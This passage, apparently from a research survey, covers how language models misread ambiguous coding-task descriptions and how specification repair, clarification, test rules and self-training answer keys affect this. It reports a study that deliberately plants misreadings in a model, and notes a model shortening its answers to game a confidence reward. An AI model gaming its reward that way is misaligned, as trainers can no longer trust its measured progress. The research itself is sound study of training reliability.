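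SpecFix can't directly tell a misreading from a coding error, since either can make a program fail an example. Instead, it rewrites the task description and checks whether newly generated programs behave differently. If they do, the old wording was probably part of the problem, because rewording a task shouldn't fix a coding error. This evidence is imperfect, since a more detailed description can also help a model avoid a bug. But when Jia and colleagues gave descriptions repaired for one model to other models, those models' success rates rose by about 10 percent of their earlier values, which suggests that many of the faults were in the text and not specific to one model.

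Across four models and three benchmarks, SpecFix changed 44 percent of the descriptions. The share of correct programs rose by a relative 31 percent on those tasks and by 4.1 percentage points over all tasks. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and the experiment involved no training.

The rewrites sometimes made results worse. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4o rewrote 120 descriptions from one benchmark. In each of three runs, its success rate rose on 28 to 37 of those tasks and fell on 16 to 18.

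Most of the benefit came from the worked examples. Jia and colleagues tested the two goals separately and together, using GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The relative increase in success rate was 0.9 percent from making the programs agree with one another, 4.2 percent from making them agree with the examples, and 6.8 percent from doing both.

When a description has no examples, SpecFix can only make the programs agree with one another, so it favors the reading that is already most common. This could be worse than leaving the description unchanged. If 18 of 20 programs implemented "at most 5" as "below 5", the rewritten description would say "below 5". Any coder or tester that read it correctly would then repeat the mistake, as would a person checking programs against it.

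### Readings the model never produces

Grouping can list only the readings that appear in the sample, which is its main weakness. Another of Jia and colleagues' tasks was to remove repeated connections from a list of connections between points. This could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection, or keeping the first copy and removing the rest. The description's example has the connections 1–2, 2–3 and 2–1, and expects only 2–3 to remain. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs also kept 1–2.

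The entropy was therefore zero, and ClarifyGPT's rule would have classified the task as clear. SpecFix detected the problem only because the programs failed the example, and would otherwise have left the description unchanged.

Larger samples help when the model sometimes produces the missing reading. If a reading appears with probability q, the chance that none of 20 programs contains it is (1 − q)²⁰. This is 12 percent when q is 0.1 and 82 percent when q is 0.01. Including programs from other models can also add readings to the list, but not when all the models make the same mistake, as all six of Sharifloo and colleagues' models did with the nested brackets.

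### Putting the task into logic

Another way to find differences is to have the model translate the task into a formal specification, a logical statement of which outputs are allowed for each input. A program called a solver can then compare two specifications. If it finishes in time, it either proves that they allow the same outputs or produces an input for which they differ. This is more reliable than generating inputs and hoping that one lands on a boundary, but it works only for tasks the model can express in logic.

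*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applied this method to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement several times, and the solver compared every pair of translations. Some translations disagreed for 12 of the requirements. In the paper's example, a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40°C. One translation includes both limits, another includes neither, and a third includes only the upper one. The solver returns 33 and 40 as the temperatures to ask about.

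The model then used these cases to rewrite the 12 requirements, and new translations of each requirement agreed with one another. This shows that the new wording was clearer to the model, but not that the model had chosen the right limits. Hall and Eiers therefore have the user review the final text.

Repeated translations can still share a mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to make this less likely by having the model specify each task in two formal languages. The model first writes ten specifications in ordinary logic. An algorithm then builds two small languages from fragments of these, cutting the formulas in different places for each language. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but the model has to assemble the logic differently in each. It writes ten new specifications in each language,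 and the system accepts one only if the solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language.

Using different languages made errors somewhat more independent. Dai and colleagues compared pairs of wrong specifications and found that on HumanEval+, 25.2 percent were wrong in exactly the same way when both were written in ordinary logic, compared with 21.9 percent when they were written in different languages. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10.1 to 5.7 percent. These errors include mistakes in writing logic as well as misreadings of the task.

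Specifications that passed the check were correct more often than those chosen for being the most common, by an average of 23 percentage points across tasks and models (95 percent interval, 8 to 38). However, the system accepted a specification for only 30 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73 and 49 percent for the most common specification. For most of the tasks where it accepted a wrong specification, none of the ten original ones had been right, so changing the language doesn't remove the problem of readings that the model never produces.

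The method can reveal a rare reading, though. One HumanEval task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the task doesn't specify the result when the second word is empty. Of 22 valid specifications in ordinary logic, 13 required "true" for that case, matching the benchmark, while two formed a group that required "false". In one of the new languages, eight of ten required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". Sampling either new language alone would have suggested that the model was fairly sure of the answer. Dai and colleagues found this case while inspecting results by hand, so it doesn't show how often the method exposes an ambiguity.

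### Asking the model what is unclear

The most direct way to list readings is to ask the model for them, but models are poor judges of which descriptions need clarifying. Jia and colleagues had models decide whether each description was ambiguous and, if so, rewrite it to state the most likely reading. GPT-4o rewrote 63 percent of the descriptions in HumanEval+ and 83 percent of those in a similar benchmark, MBPP+. Its success rate then fell by about 2 percentage points on both. Flagging most of the tasks also does little to help a developer choose which ones a person should review.

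When models can either ask a question or start coding, they usually make the opposite mistake. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming-contest problems. One shortened problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The model could ask up to six questions, one at a time, and received the missing detail if it asked the right question.

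When one detail was missing, DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model without extended reasoning, asked about it 30 percent of the time. When two were missing, no model without extended reasoning asked about both more than 8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.3 questions per problem, although the problems were missing 1.6 details on average. Letting it reason at length before answering didn't help. The models did better on missing units and rounding rules than on missing rules for comparing items or breaking ties.

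Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, got much higher scores from some of the same model families. They made 2,250 unclear tasks by removing the goal or technical conditions, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. In its first reply, the best coding agent asked questions covering 87 percent of the points needed to understand the user's goal and 66 percent of the missing technical conditions. The gap probably has two causes. A task without a goal is more obviously incomplete than one that omits a tie-breaking rule. Also, the model is expected to reply with questions in *ClarEval*, whereas in ClarifyCodeBench it can decide that none are needed. Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

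Both also measure how well models detect that someone has removed information. A model that misreads "at most 5" has all the information it needs, so it finds nothing to clarify.

### Supplying the missing rules

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested the effect of telling the tester how to treat unclear cases. They wrote eight small tasks, most of which leave out how to handle some unusual input. For example, one task is to limit a number to a given range, but its description doesn't specify what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one.

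A coder wrote a program from the description. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the tester, then wrote a fixed number of tests without seeing the program, and the coder used the failures to repair it. The final program was checked for correctness against hidden tests written by hand.

The comparison changed one line of the tester's prompt. The baseline line was an instruction to include invalid inputs, errors and boundary cases. The other version listed the task's full rules, about five per task, with an instruction to write one test for each. The share of programs that ended up correct rose from 62 percent with the baseline to 100 percent with the rules. The gain was the same size for three coders, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

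That one line supplied the rules, split them into a list and added an instruction to test each one. Haeri and Ghelichi separated the effects of these three changes using 30 faulty programs from the same tasks.

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| The description only | 0 of 30 |
| The description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The description, with an instruction to list the required behaviors first | 2 of 30 |
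| The description, with an instruction to test unusual inputs | 18 of 30 |
| The description, with an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 of 30 |
| The description and the rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The description and the rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

The information in the rules accounts for nearly all of the gain. A tester given the rules as plain prose caught 27 faulty programs, while one that planned its tests carefully without the rules caught two. The property-based tests did almost as well, but two of 15 sets rejected the reference solution because they treated "IIII" as an invalid Roman numeral, a restriction that wasn't in the rules.

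Generating more tests did not make up for the missing rules. On six further tasks, with rules taken from published standards and common conventions, one set of baseline tests caught 9 of 29 faulty programs. Two sets together caught 15, and eight sets also caught 15. Tests based on the rules caught all 29. The baseline tester repeated the same unusual inputs and never tried others, such as an internet address with a leading zero.

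The rules also prevented false alarms. On three other tasks, the baseline tests rejected correct programs in 33 percent of checks, while the tests based on the rules rejected none. One of these tasks was to convert a positive number to a spreadsheet column name. Three separately drawn sets of baseline tests all tried 0 and expected an error, but the reference solution returns an empty string. In another experiment, where the tester could see the faulty program, the baseline tests caught none of 24 faulty programs, down from seven, while the tests based on the rules still caught all 24.

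A model can't easily write these rules for itself. When Sonnet 4.6 derived rules from the description alone, tests based on them caught only 47 percent of the faulty programs. For the range task, it wrote a harmless rule about equal limits and missed the case where the limits are reversed. When Haeri and Ghelichi told it to concentrate on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty program but rejected correct ones 33 percent of the time, because some of the new rules were guesses. Listing possibilities helped the tester find the unclear cases, but it needed outside information to decide what should happen in them.

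The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. All 30 faulty programs came from just five tasks, which Haeri and Ghelichi had written for this purpose. The hidden tests required behavior that the descriptions left out, so some of the "faulty" programs had made reasonable choices, and a tester that knew the rules caught them, as one would expect. Tests based on rules had no advantage on 24 HumanEval tasks with clearer descriptions, where they caught 13 of 22 faulty programs and the baseline tests caught 14. The baseline result was also unstable, rising from 18 of the original 30 faulty programs to all 30 when Haeri and Ghelichi ran the same tester through a different service.

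### What training can do with the list

Once a system has listed the possible readings of a training task, a developer can ask a person which one is right, rewrite the task, accept every defensible reading, or drop the task. Most of the evidence for asking and rewriting comes from finished code.

Asking a person gives the most reliable answer, and the grouping limits how many questions are needed. In the running illustration, where 10 percent of tasks are tempting to misread, suppose that the model writes 20 programs per task, that misreadings are their only errors and that the inputs always separate the readings. The programs then disagree on about 250 of every 1,000 tasks. If a person answers one question about each of these, only the 12 tasks where all 20 programs share the misreading remain misread. Asking only when at least two programs disagree with the rest reduces the questions to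 about 76 but leaves 39 tasks misread.

Each answer also makes an unusually good trusted test, because its input always separates the readings. On ClarifyCodeBench, giving models the answers to all the key questions brought their success rates close to what they achieve with the complete descriptions. *ClarifyCoder* (2025) fine-tunes models on synthetic examples to ask for clarification, which is a different skill from writing code that follows the right reading.

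Rewriting the task, as SpecFix does, can help both the coder and the tester, as long as something other than the majority reading determines the new wording. However, a coder that trains only on the clearer text never practices on the phrase it misreads. If the original was clear and the model misread it, a developer could give the tester the new wording and the coder the old wording, but doing this when the original was ambiguous would penalize the coder for a reasonable reading.

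Accepting every defensible reading avoids that penalty. The system needs a full set of expected outputs for each reading, and a program must match one whole set. For "between 3 and 5", a program that returns 3 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8 has included the endpoints, so it must return 5 for 3, 3, 3, 4, 5. If the system checked each list separately and accepted any reading's answer, a program could include the endpoints on one list, exclude them on the next, and still pass.

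The list may include a misreading of a clear task. Programs based on that misreading would then earn the same reward as correct ones, so training wouldn't correct it. SpecFix, ClarifyCodeBench, and the experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi all assume one right answer per task, so they provide no evidence on this option.

Dropping the task takes the least effort, and people who build datasets already do it, as they did for MBPP. In the illustration, though, dropping every task on which the 20 programs disagree removes 88 percent of the tasks that the model usually misreads, the ones that could have taught it the right reading.

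## Does a more independent answer key correct a misreading during training?

An independent answer key can stop training from rewarding a misreading, but the model may still misread the task. Most experiments so far can't show whether it does, because they checked or repaired finished code. To test this, Chauhan and colleagues planted two misreadings in a small model, trained it on tasks it wrote itself, and varied where the answers came from.

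### What running a program can settle

In self-play, a model writes its own training tasks and then solves them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example that uses no human-written tasks. In one of its task types, the model writes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model must predict the output. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained with this system improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks.

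He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that tools such as compilers provide rewards that don't depend on what the model believes. That is true when the question is what a program does. But if the model wrote the program to implement a description, the program's output also depends on how the model interpreted that description.

Chauhan and colleagues tried both situations with Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. In the first, the model was given the program and predicted its output, as in *Absolute Zero*. The researchers tracked two mistakes that the model already made about Python. One was about rounding. The model usually expected 54.5 to round to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number and returns 54. Three rounds of training on Python's actual outputs cut this mistake from about 61 percent of sampled answers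 to 4 percent in both runs. The other mistake, about dividing negative numbers, fell from about 41 percent to 10 percent in one run and 6 percent in the other. Both mistakes remained much more common in comparison runs that never trained on such cases. Training on the results of running code therefore does correct a model's mistakes about how code behaves.

### Two planted misreadings

In the second situation, the model saw only a one-sentence description and a function call. The researchers had fine-tuned it to read "at most n" as "below n" and to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, so it took the second smallest of 3, 5, 7 and 8 to be 7 instead of 5. With strong planting, the model misread "at most" in 92 percent of sampled answers and "k-th smallest" in all of them. With weak planting, the figures were 75 and 99 percent.

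Each round of training had five steps:

1. The model received 3,000 requests to write a task, about 30 percent of them on topics involving one of the two phrases. For each request it wrote a description, a program that carried it out, and one call to that program.
2. The system computed the answer key for each task.
3. The model solved each task eight times, seeing the description and the call but not the program.
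4. The system kept the tasks on which between one and seven of the eight answers matched the key.
5. The model trained on up to two matching solutions for each of these tasks, and the trained model began the next round.

In these tasks, the model has to give a program's output rather than write code, so it was practicing something closer to the tester's job of working out an expected value from a description. Chauhan and colleagues chose such tasks because writing code can hide a mistake. For example, a program that calls Python's rounding function gives the right result even if the model would round the number incorrectly itself.

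The first kind of answer key was the output of the program that the model had written along with the task. The second was the output of a new program, which the model from before planting wrote from the same description. A control used the first kind of key but left out tasks about the two phrases.

The table gives the share of sampled answers that were right after three rounds. The answers were measured on distinguishing inputs for "at most n", which are lists that contain n.

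| Run | Before training | Key from the model's own code | Key from the model before planting | No tasks about the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% | 1% | 28% | 2% |
| Weak planting, first run | 5% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% | 3% | 29% | 4% |

The answer key from the model's own code never helped. The researchers audited 1,302 of the tasks about "at most", and this key repeated the misreading on all of them. The setup nearly guaranteed this, because fine-tuning had taught the model to write programs with that misreading.

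The answer key from the earlier model raised the share of right answers in all four runs, and the share reached 88 percent in the one run that continued for six rounds. But the researchers knew that the earlier model lacked the planted error, so the result is an upper limit on what an independent key might achieve. A developer who doesn't know which phrases a model misreads can't choose a key writer on that basis, and models from different families share many errors.

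Even this key writer, the model before planting, sometimes made the other misreading. When asked for the k-th smallest, it sometimes counted from zero, as Python does for list positions. This error made its programs give the wrong answer on 5 to 8 percent of such tasks in the strong runs and 26 to 34 percent in the weak ones. None of the descriptions mentioned a position or an index that would have justified counting from zero.

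### Three conditions for a correction

For training to correct a misreading directly, Chauhan and colleagues argue, at least one task must meet three conditions:

- The task touches the error, meaning that the misreading and the correct reading give different answers.
- The key contradicts the misreading and gives the right answer.
- The solver sometimes finds the right answer, so that there is a correct solution to train on.

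The key from the model's own code fails the second condition. The third condition explains why the two planted misreadings responded so differently to the independent key. In the strong run that continued for six rounds, the rate at which the model misread "at most" fell from 92 percent to 3 percent, but the model still miscounted "k-th smallest" 96 percent of the time. The key was right on 395 of the 428 "k-th smallest" tasks that the researchers could check in the first round, but only one task from that topic passed the filter, because the solver almost never gave the right answer.

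If each of the eight answers is independently right with probability c, a task with a correct key passes the filter with probability

1 − (1 − c)⁸ − c⁸

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all eight answers are wrong and that all eight are right. If the model misreads a phrase nine times out of ten, 57 percent of the tasks pass. That falls to 8 percent if it misreads the phrase 99 times out of 100, and to 0.8 percent if it misreads it 999 times out of 1,000.

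The formula gives the same result for c and 1 − c, so if every answer follows one of the two readings, the filter keeps the same tasks whether the key is right or wrong, and the key only determines which answers the model trains on. In the first round of one weak run, the filter kept 90 tasks about "at most" using the key from the model's own code, and the model trained on the misreading in 88 of them.

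Reinforcement learning ignores groups with equal rewards, and other training methods add similar filters. In *Absolute Zero*, the model earns nothing for proposing a task that it solves every time or never, and otherwise earns 1 minus its success rate. In ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues discard a problem before training if its table of passes and failures has too few distinct patterns. This removes any problem for which all the programs and tests share the same misreading.

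Hints can help a solver that never succeeds. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) raised the average reward on hard mathematics problems from 0.091 to 0.790 by including a full reference solution in the prompt. For problems on which every attempt fails, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from one failed attempt and a reference solution. For a misreading, the hint could be "a price equal to the limit counts". But somebody has to know which phrase the solver is misreading, and the solver must later get the answer right without the hint. Chauhan and colleagues suggested hints but did not try them.

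Once a model starts to correct a misreading, the correction can speed up quickly. In the strong run that did best, the number of "at most" tasks that passed the filter rose from 9 to 38, 76 and then 114 per round as the model gave more right answers. In the other strong run, it went from 17 to 25 and then 24, and the share of right answers reached only 28 percent. The run that started with the fewest usable tasks improved the most, so early counts poorly predict how fast a correction will happen.

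A misreading can also change with little or no direct training. In one later run, the model began to abandon its misreading of "k-th smallest" after training on only eight tasks about it, two of which had the wrong answer. A nearly identical run showed no such change. In one of the two comparison runs on Python's behavior, the rounding mistake fell from 61 to 37 percent although the model never trained on a task that exposed it, but in the other run it hardly fell.

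### New errors after the correction

The model that learned to include prices equal to the limit also began to include prices above it. For the list 3, 4, 6, 8 and a limit of 5, the correct reading and the old misreading both give 2. After training with the independent key, the model increasingly answered 3 because it also counted the 6.

Chauhan and colleagues measured this with 50 lists that did not contain the limit. In the most successful run, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7 percent before training to 38 percent after three rounds and 46 percent after six. The share reached 18 to 24 percent in the other three runs and stayed at or below 7 percent under the other two arrangements. The error was most common when the list contained the number just above the limit, and it never occurred when no number in the list exceeded the limit.

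The six-round run looked like an almost complete success on distinguishing inputs, with 88 percent of answers right. But on lists without the limit, the number of right answers out of 50 fell from 37 to 23 when the model gave its single most likely answer. A test that used only distinguishing inputs would have missed this drop.

One likely cause is that the training data did not rule out the new mistake. Of the 10,924 "at most" tasks that the model wrote in the runs with the independent key, only four had a price list that did not include the limit, n. Every correction therefore taught the model to also count prices equal to n. The mistaken rule, "count everything up to the nearest price at or above n", fits those corrections as well as the right rule does.

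The filter may have made this worse by checking only the final answer. In 11 percent of the training solutions the researchers could analyze, the model listed a price above the limit and still arrived at the right total. In another solution, the model said it would count values below 9, included a 13, and still got the correct count of 4. Training on such solutions rewards the faulty reasoning along with the answer. The planted examples also always included the limit in the list, so the model may have learned to expect it there. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

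Correcting the model to match Python's behavior also had side effects. The remainder when −90 is divided by 9 is 0. After training on Python's outputs, the model answered 9 or made the equivalent mistake on 29 to 38 percent of such questions, up from 10 percent before. In a comparison run without the relevant cases, the model also picked up this habit to some extent, so the answer key was not the only cause.

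### When the generator changes the task

The obvious remedy is to train on lists that don't contain the limit, so Chauhan and colleagues changed half of the "at most" requests to ask for such lists. Over nine rounds of task writing, the model produced 2,061 tasks in response to these requests that the researchers could check, and all of them had the limit in the list.

The model had put the request into the description. Some descriptions stated that no value equals n, but the call then used a list containing n, so the description didn't determine an answer. Others redefined the task, for instance by adding that "the cap value itself does not count", which made leaving out the limit correct.

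The independent key writer followed these descriptions and also excluded the limit itself, so its answers agreed with the misreading on hundreds of tasks. On the redefined tasks, those answers were correct. A better key can't correct the misreading there, because those tasks no longer use "at most" in its ordinary sense.

The researchers did not notice this until after the runs. They had assumed that the list lacked the limit whenever the two keys agreed, since the two readings differ only when the limit is present. In one run they used this rule to select extra training tasks, and the model trained on 51 to 83 of them per round, none of which had the intended kind of list. After three rounds, the models in the two runs with the changed requests answered 14 and 10 percent of the distinguishing questions correctly, compared with 58 and 28 percent in the original strong runs. The scores may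 be lower because the mislabeled tasks reinforced the misreading, or because fewer useful "at most" tasks remained.

Planting explains only part of this behavior. Given the same requests, the model before planting left the limit out of the list in 27 percent of its tasks, but more than half of the rest contained a false condition or a redefinition. Neither model wrote such clauses when asked simply for a task about "at most", so the wording of the requests seems to have prompted them.

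This problem affects training loops in which the model writes the task descriptions. CURE and ZeroCoder start from existing programming problems, so their models can misread a description but can't change it. A developer who lets a model rewrite unclear descriptions before training reintroduces some of the risk.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

An answer key from the model's own code resembles a broader group of methods that reward a model when its answers agree with each other. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a widely used version, in which the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the key, and each matching answer earns a reward of 1. Most of this research uses mathematics problems, where answers are short and easy to compare.

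He, Zuo and colleagues show that such a reward sharpens whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers match the majority. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, the new share would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. With β = 1, a misreading on 90 percent of samples rises to 96 percent after one round and 98.5 percent after two. The correct reading falls from 10 percent to 1.5 percent. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

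The researchers also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident answers. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model preferred at the start, whether or not it was correct. In longer runs on thousands of problems, accuracy first rose and then collapsed, even with the most stable settings they found.

Average accuracy can rise during training even as a model gets worse at some problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training with majority votes. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models learned to solve 0.7 percent of the problems from scratch and got worse at 21.6 percent. Overall accuracy still improved because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.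 The losses varied widely by model. On one benchmark, a three-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 54 percent of the problems, and Qwen3-4B at less than 1 percent.

Which answer wins can depend on luck early in training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyzed questions on which two answers start out almost equally common. In their simplest model, the less common answer wins with probability

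P(Z > g / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal random variable, g is the initial gap between the two answers on a logarithmic scale, η is the size of each training step, and σ measures the noise from sampling. Smaller steps make the fraction larger, so they favor the answer that was ahead at the start. A cautious learning rate would therefore not rescue a correct reading that begins in the minority. In their experiments, once an answer reached a probability of 95 percent, no other answer overtook it on any of the 1,792 questions that they kept training on.

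Code poses an additional difficulty because two correct programs can look quite different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded a small model for confidence in its own output. One of the four rewards they tried raised the model's score on a coding benchmark to 16.6 percent after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4 percent that training on real tests reached by step 100. But all four rewards later stopped helping or did harm. By step 100, the model's answers had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, because short answers were an easy way to raise measured confidence.

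### Why wrong keys sometimes do little harm

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), which compared how majority-vote rewards change a model with how correct answers would change it. Across five models, the two changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction, even though many of the majority answers were wrong. A single training step combines hundreds of problems, so unrelated errors mostly cancel out. A problem's own answer key accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem.

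Errors that follow a common rule distort training more than random errors do. Reversing 20 percent of the correct rewards at random left the resulting update pointing in about the same direction as the correct one, with a cosine of about 1 between them. Reversing the same share by a rule based on the length of the answer lowered the cosine to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31 percent of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training moved the model slightly away from the correct direction.

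A misread phrase is probably closer to the second case. A model that reads "at most" as "below" makes the same mistake in every task that contains the phrase, so the errors should accumulate. They would also affect a much smaller share of tasks than the length rule did, and the update might still look good overall while the model's reading of that phrase got worse. Wilson and colleagues studied mathematics and did not test this.

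Their results offer some hope of indirect correction. After training on majority votes, the model's most common answer became right on 13 of 66 difficult problems where it had been wrong, none of which were in the training data. Training on correct answers did better in the end, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard benchmark from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, while training on majority votes raised it to 77.2 percent.

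Several researchers have tried to filter out the wrong votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority answers, but this requires knowing which ones are wrong. *CoVerRL* (2026) has the same model check the majority answer before using it as the key. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this check raised average accuracy from 24.1 to 27.6 percent for the small Llama model and from 57.6 to 58.0 percent for Qwen3-4B. A checker that misreads the question the same way the majority did would approve the mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this kind of bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

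An answer key from other models is the closest practical substitute for the one that Chauhan and colleagues used. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a model on those of its solutions that matched the consensus of several other models. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by 4.5 points with this key, 1.5 points with the model's own majority answer as the key, and 5.5 points with the correct answers. A second model gained 8.5 points with the other models' consensus and 9.0 with its own majority answer. Whether the outside key works better than the model's own majority answer therefore appears to depend on the model. Neither comparison tracked a particular misreading.

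### What one small experiment leaves open

Chauhan and colleagues trained one four-billion-parameter model, mostly for three rounds. In the experiments on misreadings, each round used at most a few hundred examples. The independent key did better in all four runs, but its advantage ranged from 18 to 58 percentage points. The six-round result and the experiments with changed requests come from single runs. A larger model, longer training or reinforcement learning might behave differently.

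Planted misreadings may also differ from natural ones. The fine-tuning gave the model a fixed way of writing the program and the list, which is why almost every task contained the limit. A natural misreading might appear in the model's answers but not always in its code, so its own programs would sometimes conflict with the misreading. The researchers also didn't ask people whether they read the descriptions the same way.

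Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a key writer from another model family, whose errors the researchers don't know in advance. Such a key would probably share the misreading on some tasks and contradict it on others, which could still help. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept one kind of wrong answer 80 percent of the time instead of every time, training on arithmetic was slow but no longer collapsed fully, and at 50 percent it was almost normal. However, their checker's only mistake was accepting wrong answers, while a key writer that misreads a task also rejects correct ones.

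The step from predicting outputs to writing code is also untested. A program must handle every input, and several tests can score it at once, so a single test whose list includes the limit could expose the misreading. A second test whose list leaves out the limit would catch the new error of counting prices above it. Corrections might then be cleaner than they were here, if the tests include both kinds of list.

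### What to log in a real run

For each misreading that developers already suspect, they can track the three conditions by recording three counts in every round: how many tasks touch the error, on how many of those the key contradicts the misreading, and how many of those survive the filter. A zero count shows which step is blocking the correction. Developers should check the inputs themselves, because Chauhan and colleagues' shortcut of comparing two keys was wrong on every task that they could check. Developers should also check any descriptions that a model writes.

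Progress is best measured on a fixed set of questions that the model never trains on. Half could use inputs that distinguish the two readings, and half could use similar inputs on which both readings agree. Counting right answers, misread answers and other errors separately also helps. In the strong runs with the key from the model's own code, the misreading fell from about 92 to 81 percent of answers, but the model had only replaced it with other wrong answers. Checking the reasoning in a sample of the training solutions would show how many reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

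Unsuspected misreadings are harder to monitor. Lin and colleagues recommend recording how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next. In their experiments, this rate fell sharply before accuracy did, so it gave a warning without requiring any trusted answers. Another useful sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on a small trusted set falls, as He, Zuo and colleagues saw before their models collapsed.

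A small set of trusted, labeled problems can also keep the training signal calibrated. Fan and colleagues used as few as ten to adjust ZeroCoder's selection rule as the coder and tester changed. With one seven-billion-parameter model, this increased the relative improvement in code generation from 14.5 to 21.6 percent. Ten problems can indicate how far to trust the tests in general, but they are unlikely to include the phrase that the model misreads. The rate at which answers change also won't reveal a misreading that appears in every sample, because the majority answer never changes.
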